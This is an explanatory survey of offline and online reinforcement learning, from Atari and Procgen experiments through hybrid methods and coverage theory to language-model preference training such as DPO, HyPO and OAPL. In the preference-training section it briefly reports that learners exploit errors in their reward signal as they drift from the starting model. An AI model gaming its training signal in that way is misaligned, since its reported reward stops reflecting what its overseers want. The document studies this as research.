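Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution". They add that strong regularisation, which the agents in their main experiments lacked, may prevent this. Most of the methods in the previous section that beat their datasets included a penalty or some form of pessimism, so the tandem results don't show that offline learning in general must perform worse than its dataset.

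### How mistakes correct themselves

In the earlier example, ten untried actions each gave a reward of 0.4 and action a gave 0.5. An offline learner nearly always picked one of the untried actions, and the resulting policy gets 0.1 less reward than action a each time anyone uses it.

An online learner makes the same choice only once. It receives 0.4, corrects that estimate and tries the action with the next-highest one. On average, about three of the ten estimates exceed 0.5, so the learner settles on action a after about three such attempts. Trying an overestimated action produces the data needed to correct its estimate, which a fixed dataset may lack.

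Underestimates don't correct themselves in this way. Suppose one of the ten untried actions has a true reward of 0.8. With the same errors as before (a standard deviation of 0.2), its estimate has a 7% chance of falling below 0.5. If it does, a learner that always picks the highest estimate never tries that action. Finding it takes deliberate exploration, such as an occasional random action.

The same process can explain why performance dips when a learner switches from offline to online training. A learner that has stayed close to its data earns 0.5. Once it starts to act on its own estimates, it earns 0.4 for a few attempts before it returns to 0.5 or finds something better. With a neural network, the dip can last longer because correcting one estimate also changes others. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* (Ni, 2026) suggests that the observed drops also occur because researchers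 usually train the offline policy for immediate use, not as a starting point for further learning.

### New levels and new instructions

In the tandem study, both agents played the game that produced the data. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested learners in situations that were new to all of them. It used Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates, with 200 levels for training and 100 for testing. Fully trained agents using PPO, a common online method, supplied a million expert records per game.

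Every offline method did worse than PPO, the behaviour policy that had produced the data, on both the training levels and the new ones. Behaviour cloning was the best of them. It also beat the offline reinforcement learning methods on mixed data whose average return was about three quarters of the expert's, where one would expect those methods to have the advantage.

Unlike the tandem study, this comparison doesn't hold the amount of data fixed. PPO trained for 25 million steps, 25 times the size of the standard dataset. But PPO didn't train on the test levels either, so its lead on them must come from what it learned on the training levels.

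When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level, the gap largely disappeared. With expert data, the offline methods did about as well as PPO in most games. With mixed data, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games. One exception was Chaser, which has several unpredictable moving characters and where most methods had difficulty matching the average return in the data.

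Variety in the data mattered more than quantity. With the dataset fixed at a million records, raising the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000 considerably improved results on new levels. Using ten times as many records from the same 200 levels improved those results only slightly.

The same study includes WebShop, a simulated shopping site with over a million products, where the agent must find and buy an item that matches a written description. Behaviour cloning, trained on 452 human demonstrations, again did better on new instructions than the two offline reinforcement learning methods. Longer training raised scores on the training instructions but lowered them on new ones. The main WebShop experiment had no online learner, so it doesn't measure what interaction would add.

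### Offline data first, then interaction

A learner can use both fixed data and interaction. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021) report in *Policy Finetuning* that Kalashnikov and colleagues found a small amount of online training considerably improved policies trained only on offline data. Some 2026 systems, such as the robot arms and the driving model in the opening section, work this way. Their new records come from situations the current policy got into, including its mistakes.

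Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, turned the combination into a method with a guarantee, which they call Hy-Q. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy that takes the highest-rated action under the current Q-function.
2. Add the resulting records to the online data.
3. Fit a new Q-function to the offline and online records together by fitted Q-iteration.

A small example shows what the second step contributes. From the start, action L leads to a state B, where every action gives reward 1. Action R leads to a state C, where one of two actions gives reward 1 and the other gives 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. This leaves two candidates for Q*, both of which give L and R the value 1. The offline data contain only the start and B. They cover an optimal policy, which takes L, but the learner may break the tie in favour of R and then choose the wrong action in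 C. An offline learner can't discover this mistake. If Hy-Q makes it, it receives 0 where its Q-function predicted 1, discards that candidate, and acts optimally from then on.

The general argument works the same way. For any comparison policy π and the learner's current policy, which is greedy with respect to f, the shortfall splits in two:

J(π) − J(learner) = [ J(π) − f's predicted return ] + [ f's predicted return − J(learner) ].

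The first bracket is small if f has small Bellman errors along π's path, which it does when the offline data cover π. The second is the sum of f's Bellman errors along the learner's path. If f predicts a return of 8 and the actual return is 5, those errors add up to 3, and the new data contain evidence of them. So either the learner is already about as good as π, or it has just collected data that will improve its Q-function.

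Song and colleagues assume that the environment satisfies Bellman completeness and has low *bilinear rank*. The rank condition, which is similar to the low Bellman rank of the earlier guarantees, limits how often the learner's predictions can fail on new data. Under these assumptions, Hy-Q approaches the return of the best policy that the offline data cover. It uses neither pessimism nor deliberate exploration, and its computation consists of ordinary regressions. For the van, the guaranteed return is 8. Hy-Q might also try the ferry, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

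The offline records must keep a fixed share of the training data. If a learner starts with 100,000 offline records and samples uniformly from all its data, those records make up a tenth of each batch after 900,000 online steps and a hundredth after 9.9 million. The network can then forget what it learned from them. Hy-Q avoids this by giving both sources similar weight throughout training.

Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q with 100,000 offline records on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard to explore. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as a novelty-seeking online method designed for this game. Conservative Q-Learning, using the offline records alone, failed completely. Behaviour cloning did reasonably well when at least 80% of the records came from an expert and failed when half came from a random policy.

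The mixture doesn't always reduce the amount of data needed. Xie, Jiang and colleagues studied problems with few enough states to write the values in a table, where the learner can run a *reference policy* whose coverage number for the optimal policy is C*. It can gather data with the reference and then learn offline, or ignore the reference and explore from scratch. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is

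- H³·S·C*/ε² for the offline route;
- H³·S·A/ε² for exploring from scratch;
- at least H³·S·min{C*, A}/ε² for any method, including mixtures of the two.

With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.5, exploring from scratch takes about 1.6 million episodes. Learning offline takes about 800,000 episodes with a good reference policy (C* = 2) and 8 million with a poor one (C* = 20). In the worst case, no combination of the two approaches needs substantially fewer episodes than the better one alone.

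This changes if the reference covers only the early part of an episode. A driver who knows the best way to the depot but not the roads beyond it could get the learner there with little exploration, and the learner could then explore from the depot. Xie, Jiang and colleagues give a mixed method that needs fewer episodes than either approach alone in some problems of this kind.

Their bounds concern the number of records in the tabular setting, where each estimate depends only on its own records. The tandem effect came largely from neural networks extrapolating wrongly, so interaction can help a network in ways these bounds don't cover.

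### When exploration needs no dataset

Some environments are easy to explore from nothing, and a coverage number can identify many of them. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xie, Foster and colleagues define *coverability* as the best all-policy coverage that any dataset could provide, even one designed by somebody who knows the environment:

C_cov = the smallest, over all possible data distributions, of the largest C_π over all policies π.

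C_cov can also be calculated without using data. For each step of the episode, we add up the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state-action pair. C_cov is the largest of these sums.

In the 20-level tree from earlier, each of the 1,048,576 leaves has a policy that reaches it with certainty, so C_cov is about a million. In the 20-stage combination lock, at each step the agent is either at the current stage or at the dead end, and has two actions in either case, so C_cov is at most 4. Random data cover the lock's opening sequence poorly, but a well-designed dataset would cover every state and action.

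Xie, Foster and colleagues prove that low coverability, together with Bellman completeness, is enough for efficient exploration, even though the learner never sees the ideal dataset. The method they analyse keeps every Q-function consistent with the data so far, runs the policy of whichever one predicts the highest return, and repeats. This approach is called optimism. Jiang and Xie point out that it is the mirror image of pessimism, since both depend on knowing how uncertain each estimate is. In the earlier table of three actions, an optimistic learner would choose C, which has only five records, and keep trying it until the upper end of its range fell below that of another action.

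If the total reward is at most 1, the average shortfall after T episodes is at most about H·√(C_cov/T), times logarithmic factors. By this bound, about 160,000 episodes are enough to come within 0.1 of the optimum for the lock, and about 42 billion for the tree. The bound is loose for the lock, which a learner can open in 21 attempts, but it still distinguishes the two problems.

Camera images don't make coverability worse. If a program displayed each stage of the lock as one of a million different pictures, there would be far more states, but C_cov would not increase, provided each picture still corresponded to only one stage.

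Coverage of a single good policy is enough for several of the offline guarantees, but it doesn't help with exploration. In any environment, running the optimal policy would produce a dataset that covers that policy perfectly. In the tree, that dataset would contain one path, and a learner without access to it would still need about half a million attempts on average to find the good leaf.

Completeness also matters. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) describes problems with low coverability in which a learner with a set of candidate policies but no suitable class of value functions needs a number of episodes exponential in H. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (2023) extends the guarantee to several weaker coverage conditions, including limits on the average coverage ratio rather than its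 maximum.

### Keeping options open, or staying close to the data

The best policy to deploy today may be a poor starting point if the policy will keep learning. Ni illustrates this with two slot machines and 100 plays, where all the records come from one machine. The earlier two-action example, where a yields 0.5 and the untried b yields either 1 or 0, is a simple version.

| Total over 100 decisions | b pays 1 | b pays 0 |
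|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50 | 50 |
| Try b once, then repeat the better action | 100 | 49.5 |

A pessimistic learner always takes a. Trying b once loses 0.5 if b is the worse machine and gains 50 if b pays 1, so it is worthwhile if the chance that b pays 1 is above about 1%. A policy that tries b needs memory, because its second decision depends on the result of the first. Ni and colleagues train such policies on an ensemble of models fitted to the records. The models make similar predictions about a and different ones about b, and the policy learns to do well on average across all the models instead of in the worst one.

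Ni's objection to staying close to the data is that later training may be unable to bring back what offline training removed. With a limited budget, online fine-tuning mostly makes existing behaviours more or less frequent. If the offline policy takes a good action with probability 0.01, it will try it about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. If a penalty has pushed the probability down to one in a million, there is only about a 1% chance that it tries it at all. Ni reports that cautious offline training followed by cautious online training is stable but improves slowly. (People often train language models in two such stages, a case with its own experiments.)

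The argument reverses when a trial can do serious harm. Suppose that b gives a reward of −1,000 in the bad world instead of 0. Trying it once is then worthwhile only if the chance that it gives a reward of 1 is above 95%. Ni accepts that staying close to the data is right for a policy that people will use without further learning, and in fields such as healthcare and finance, where untried actions can be unacceptable. Jiang and Xie point out that accurate simulators of people are hard to build, so an online learner would have to make its early mistakes on real patients, students or customers.

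Trials can also be slow without being dangerous. ElFadeel, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicles, argues in *On Offline RL* (2025) that most real-world successes of reinforcement learning so far have used fresh data from the current policy or a slightly older one. Such data is quick to collect in board games. In driving and robotics, he estimates that collecting as many fresh samples as developers use to train a language model would take more than several months.

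## Language models trained on fixed responses and on their own samples

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it is a policy in the sense of the earlier sections. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far as the state, the next token as the action, and a complete response as a trajectory. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and measures whether the answer is correct or how much people like it.

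When a language model is trained offline, the fixed dataset is a set of responses with scores, or pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the responses, which may be an earlier version of the same model, a stronger model or human writers. Developers usually report how much a model improves on the one they started from, but it can improve a great deal and still be far worse than the behaviour policy.

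### Texts that never meet

When a language model generates text, the only randomness comes from the policy. The next state is always the existing text plus the new token, so the learner knows which state follows each action, and only the reward is unknown. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes these states as a tree, because the model can only append tokens.

Each state in a tree has exactly one history, so two responses pass through the same state only if they answer the same prompt and have identical tokens up to that point. If two samples agree on each next token 80% of the time, about one pair in 70,000 shares its first 50 tokens. A solution that begins "Let x be the number of eggs" and one that begins "Call the number of eggs x" share no states after the prompt, even if the rest of their text is identical.

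The tree also makes covering single steps as hard as covering whole trajectories, because the last state and action of a response identify the entire response. C_π is then the largest ratio of a complete response's probability under the policy to its probability under the data. If the behaviour policy picks between two options with equal probability at 20 decisive points, a policy that always chooses correctly has a C_π of about a million, as in the binary tree. Many analyses therefore treat the whole response as a single action.

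Stitching then has to come from the model. Suppose a prompt asks how many eggs are left when 5 break out of 3 boxes of 12. One recorded response reads "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 32" and another "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 5 = 33". Each has one correct step and a wrong answer. A learner with a separate table row for each text can't combine the correct steps, because the only recorded continuation of "3 × 12 = 36" is the wrong subtraction. A language model can combine them if it treats the two subtractions as the same kind of task. Most of its ability to subtract comes from pretraining on text outside the dataset.

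### Preference training at equal distance from the start

Offline methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) train the model directly on pairs of responses. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), π_ref is the model before this training, and β sets how strongly the model stays near it. Online methods first train a separate *reward model* to predict which response people prefer. The language model then writes new responses, and the reward model scores them.

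Online training adds less new information here than it did for robots or games. The model generates new responses, but the reward model that scores them was trained on the same fixed preferences the offline method uses, so there is no new human judgement. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that this makes an online advantage far from obvious.

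The experiments compared an offline and an online learner on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. A model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human judges and labelled every pair of responses. Both learners had 770 million parameters and used the same loss function. The offline learner trained on the labelled pairs, while the online learner trained on its own samples, which a 770-million-parameter preference model had ranked. The comparisons were made at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a model that moves further from its starting point can gain or lose more performance.

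Both learners' win rates against a fixed strong policy rose with distance, then fell as the learners began to exploit errors in their training signal. At equal distance the online learner generally won more often, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, most clearly for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner, so tuning doesn't explain the gap.

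One possible explanation is that the online learner sees a wider range of responses. To test this, researchers saved all of the online learner's samples and trained an offline learner on them. Training on the samples in the order they were generated reproduces the online run exactly. Training on them in random order is the language-model version of the tandem experiment on Atari games. In that case, the offline learner did little better than with the original pairs, except on the chatbot comparisons. Mild shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from the latest version of the model.

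Another possibility is that the original responses were too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the fully trained online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the 11-billion-parameter judge label them. The offline learner improved only slightly on its starting point and did far worse than the online policy that generated its data.

The loss may explain this, because it rewards the model for making one response more likely relative to the other. If the starting model would write each of two excellent responses once in a billion attempts, it can reduce the loss by making one twice as likely as the other and still almost never write either. The measurements fit this explanation. The offline learner came to identify the preferred response in a pair with 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online learner stayed below about 50%. But this accuracy had little to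 do with the quality of what a model wrote, and training lowered the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones, most of all offline.

The loss can't fully explain the gap between offline and online learning, because a gap remained on most of the datasets when the learner imitated only the preferred response of each pair. Larger models didn't remove the gap either. As models grew to 11 billion parameters, the learner trained on shuffled online data came much closer to the online learner on two of three tasks, but the gap for ordinary offline data shrank more slowly.

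The most effective change was to use responses close to what the starting model would write. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later, stronger versions. Such data support a first step of improvement from the starting model's own behavior.

### What the pairs leave undetermined

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain part of the online advantage through coverage. They treat each response as one action and compare learners with the policy that maximizes reward minus β times its KL divergence from π_ref.

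Suppose there are three possible responses. The reference model generates y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never generates y₃, and people like y₁ and y₂ equally. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂). A policy that gives y₁ and y₂ probability 0.5 each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.01 each and puts the remaining 0.98 on y₃, which nobody has judged.

Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the rewards implied by the policy are assumed to be nearly correct on the recorded responses. With β = 0.1 and an error of 0.01, the model can still move 9.5% of its probability to y₃. Its KL divergence from the reference and its shortfall are then both infinite.

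DPO does have a guarantee under all-policy coverage, with a shortfall of at most a constant times

C · √(average squared error of the implied rewards).

Here C must cover every policy, including one that always writes the least likely response, so C is at least one divided by that response's probability. If a 100-token response has probability 1/2 for each token, C is larger than 10³⁰.

The guarantee for online methods has the same form, but C only has to account for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because a reward model's scores are bounded. If the scores lie between −R and R, the best policy for them multiplies each probability under π_ref by exp(score/β) and rescales, so no response becomes more than exp(2R/β) times as likely, however long it is. With R = 1, that factor is about 55 when β = 0.5 and about 485 million when β = 0.1, so the guarantee is only useful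 when the penalty is fairly strong. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering one good policy isn't enough for the usual online methods.

HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on the model's own samples. Nobody scores those samples, so they add no information about which responses are good. On a summarisation task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries in 50.5% of comparisons and DPO's in 44.4%, and the divergence from the reference model was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the average score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rates on everyday instructions, DPO raised the starting model's win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. Fully online training still did better than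 HyPO on summaries.

### Good answers that the data don't contain

Shifting probability to responses outside the dataset can also be correct. Song and colleagues prove this for rewards and policies that are linear in known features, the kind of structure that determined the value of the untried dose.

Let three responses have feature values 0, 1 and 2, and let the reference model write each a third of the time. The dataset happens to contain only the first two, and people prefer the response with feature 1 in 73% of comparisons. With β = 1, that corresponds to one extra unit of reward per unit of feature. A policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the feature can fit this in only one way:

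| Feature value | In the data? | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1 | yes, usually preferred | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 2 | no | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The model becomes less likely to write either recorded response and twice as likely to write the best response, which is not in the dataset. Its average reward is higher than the reward of the best recorded response. The fall in the probability of preferred responses that Tang and colleagues observed is therefore not necessarily a sign of failure.

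This result depends on the shared feature. If the third response had a separate feature, the same pairs would provide no information about it, and DPO could just as easily raise the probability of a bad response. With a neural network, nobody can tell by inspection which case applies.

### New responses, old judgements

A reward model trained on a fixed set of preference pairs can't contain more information about the preferences than the pairs do, and neither can new samples that it scores. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* shows that online and offline preference training have the same solutions, whatever the data cover, when reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. Song and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they bound the reward model's scores but not the rewards that a DPO policy implies. They concede that an online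 method with unbounded scores could fail in the same way as DPO.

Offline and online training differ in practice. *All Roads* compares them using the same preference data, starting model and loss. The offline learner trains on the original pairs. For the online learner, the current model writes 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new pair. Each method's score is its win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

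| Training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% |
| Online DPO after one offline pass | 59.3% |

By the judge's assessment, training on the fixed pairs alone brings the model level with the human writers. Having the model write new samples adds seven points to the two-pass result, without any new human judgement.

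The proposed explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to do it from fewer examples. Training on the reward model's scores then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple way of judging. In support, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples almost as well as one the same size as the policy. If this explanation is right, online training's advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests supported that prediction. Online training added only about one point for two-word summaries and nothing when the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary.

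Better use of fixed judgements therefore explains at least some of the gains people credit to online training. An offline learner may not learn everything that can be inferred from its data.

### Reusing, refreshing and never refreshing samples

When a program can check the answer, new samples also bring new information, because the checker can mark any solution to a maths problem as right or wrong, including one that no earlier model has written.

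*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the model that writes the samples receives the latest weights. In the offline runs it is never updated, so all responses come from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The maths scores are accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems. For the instruction tasks, a reward model supplied the training signal, and the scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge.

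| Training | Refresh of the sampling model | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO | never | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO | every 100 updates | 58.9 | unstable |
| DPO | every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO | every update | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | every update | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The offline learner scored six points higher in maths than its behaviour policy, the starting model, and nearly twice as high on instructions. Refreshing the samples added about five points in maths and much more on instructions. In maths, refreshing after every hundredth update worked about as well as refreshing after every update.

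Higher scores from a reward model don't guarantee a better model overall. For example, online training on instructions alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) updates the sampling model even less often. Its method, OAPL, maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the sampling model. The optimum multiplies the sampling model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales, and OAPL trains the model towards it by ordinary regression. Suppose the sampling model solves a problem 25% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β = 1. The optimum solves the problem 48% of the time. If the trained model then becomes the sampling model for the next round, the rate rises to 71%, and another round raises it to 87%. If the sampling model is never updated, the rate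 stays at 48%. A smaller β would raise the rate more in one round, but it would also move the optimum further from the samples.

Drawing new samples from the updated model also lets it learn from harder problems. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, eight samples contain a correct solution less than 1% of the time, so there is usually no correct solution to train on. If training on other problems raises the rate to one in ten, the next eight samples contain one 57% of the time.

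For competition maths, Ritter and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and refreshed every 50 updates. OAPL scored higher on all three test sets than GRPO, whose samples were at most one update old, and it remained stable when refreshed every 100 updates. For code, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two rounds. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and trained on them for about 400 updates, then wrote solutions to 4,000 of the problems and trained again. On LiveCodeBench it matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO from the same starting model. OAPL used about 200,000 training samples and DeepCoder about 650,000. They reported the best test score among four saved versions of their model, which favours OAPL a little.

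They also counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. A model that had only learned to repeat its best existing answers more often should lose its advantage over the starting model as k grows. In maths, the trained model was still ahead at 256 attempts, so it solved problems that the starting model rarely or never solved.

The word "off-policy" in the paper's title means that a different policy, here an older version of the model, wrote the samples. "Offline" means that nobody ever collects new ones. Zhao and colleagues draw the same distinction, and it separates three practices:

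| Practice | Example | Can the learner test its new behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing samples a few updates old | GRPO with slightly delayed samples | almost at once |
| Refreshing rarely | OAPL, DPO with a refresh every 100 updates | at each refresh |
| Never refreshing | offline DPO | no |

Che's argument applies in full only to the last row. OAPL is offline between refreshes, so it can't test whether a kind of answer it has never sampled would be correct. The next refresh gives it a chance to do so.

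Many developers still sample from as recent a version of the model as they can. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes updating the sampling model's weights while it is writing responses. This made sampling up to four times as fast as waiting for every response to finish, with no loss of accuracy.

### Learning from other writers

The responses may also come from people or from a stronger model. In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) train a model without sampling from it. They use CodeNet, which contains about 14 million human solutions to some 4,000 programming problems, with each solution labelled as correct or incorrect. They train on groups of four solutions to the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect solution in each group. Training raises the probability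 of solutions that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

For a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, the table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt, by difficulty.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Imitation of recorded solutions | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
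| Offline reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 |

Imitation did best on introductory problems, while offline reinforcement learning did best on interview and competition problems. Imitation came close behind on interview problems but didn't help on competition problems. Neither method helped on a set of simple Python tasks that the starting model already solved 64% of the time. For a version with 0.5 billion parameters, offline reinforcement learning achieved large gains only after Wu and colleagues made all the weights on the training examples positive, which makes the method close to imitation.

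These gains are relative to the starting model. The behaviour policy here is human programmers whose recorded solutions are mostly correct, and nothing suggests that the model outperforms them.

Imitation normally aims to match the behaviour policy. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) studied when it succeeds. They trained an expert by online reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the same starting model to imitate the expert's responses. The student could therefore represent the expert exactly. They tested models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on Countdown (a number puzzle) and two sets of maths problems. On all three tasks, imitation from a fixed dataset matched the expert. An online variant, in which the student writes the responses and the expert's probabilities serve as feedback, was neither more accurate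 nor faster.

The result changed when the student could not represent the expert. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student fell well short of its expert, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The student's score on a test of general knowledge also fell by over 2 points, compared with less than 0.5 when the expert came from its own model family.

Zhang and colleagues prove that fixed demonstrations can be inadequate even with a perfect expert. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts. The expert nearly always gives a correct answer that the student can't produce. One time in a thousand, it gives a simpler correct answer that the student can produce but can't tell apart from a wrong one. The best student policy has a perfect return and a C_π of 1,000. With 10,000 demonstrations, the student has seen the simple answer for only about 10%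 of prompts and has to guess on the rest, so its average return is about 0.55. Seeing the simple answer for 95% of prompts would take about 300,000 demonstrations.

A student that can query the expert needs only 100 queries. For each prompt, it picks one of the two simple answers and gets the expert's probability for it. That probability is 0.001 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so either result identifies the right answer.

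How much such feedback helps depends on how well the expert's preferences match the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student online with two different 7-billion-parameter experts. On problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, one expert raised the student's score from 25.0% to 32.8%, and the other raised it only to 27.1%.
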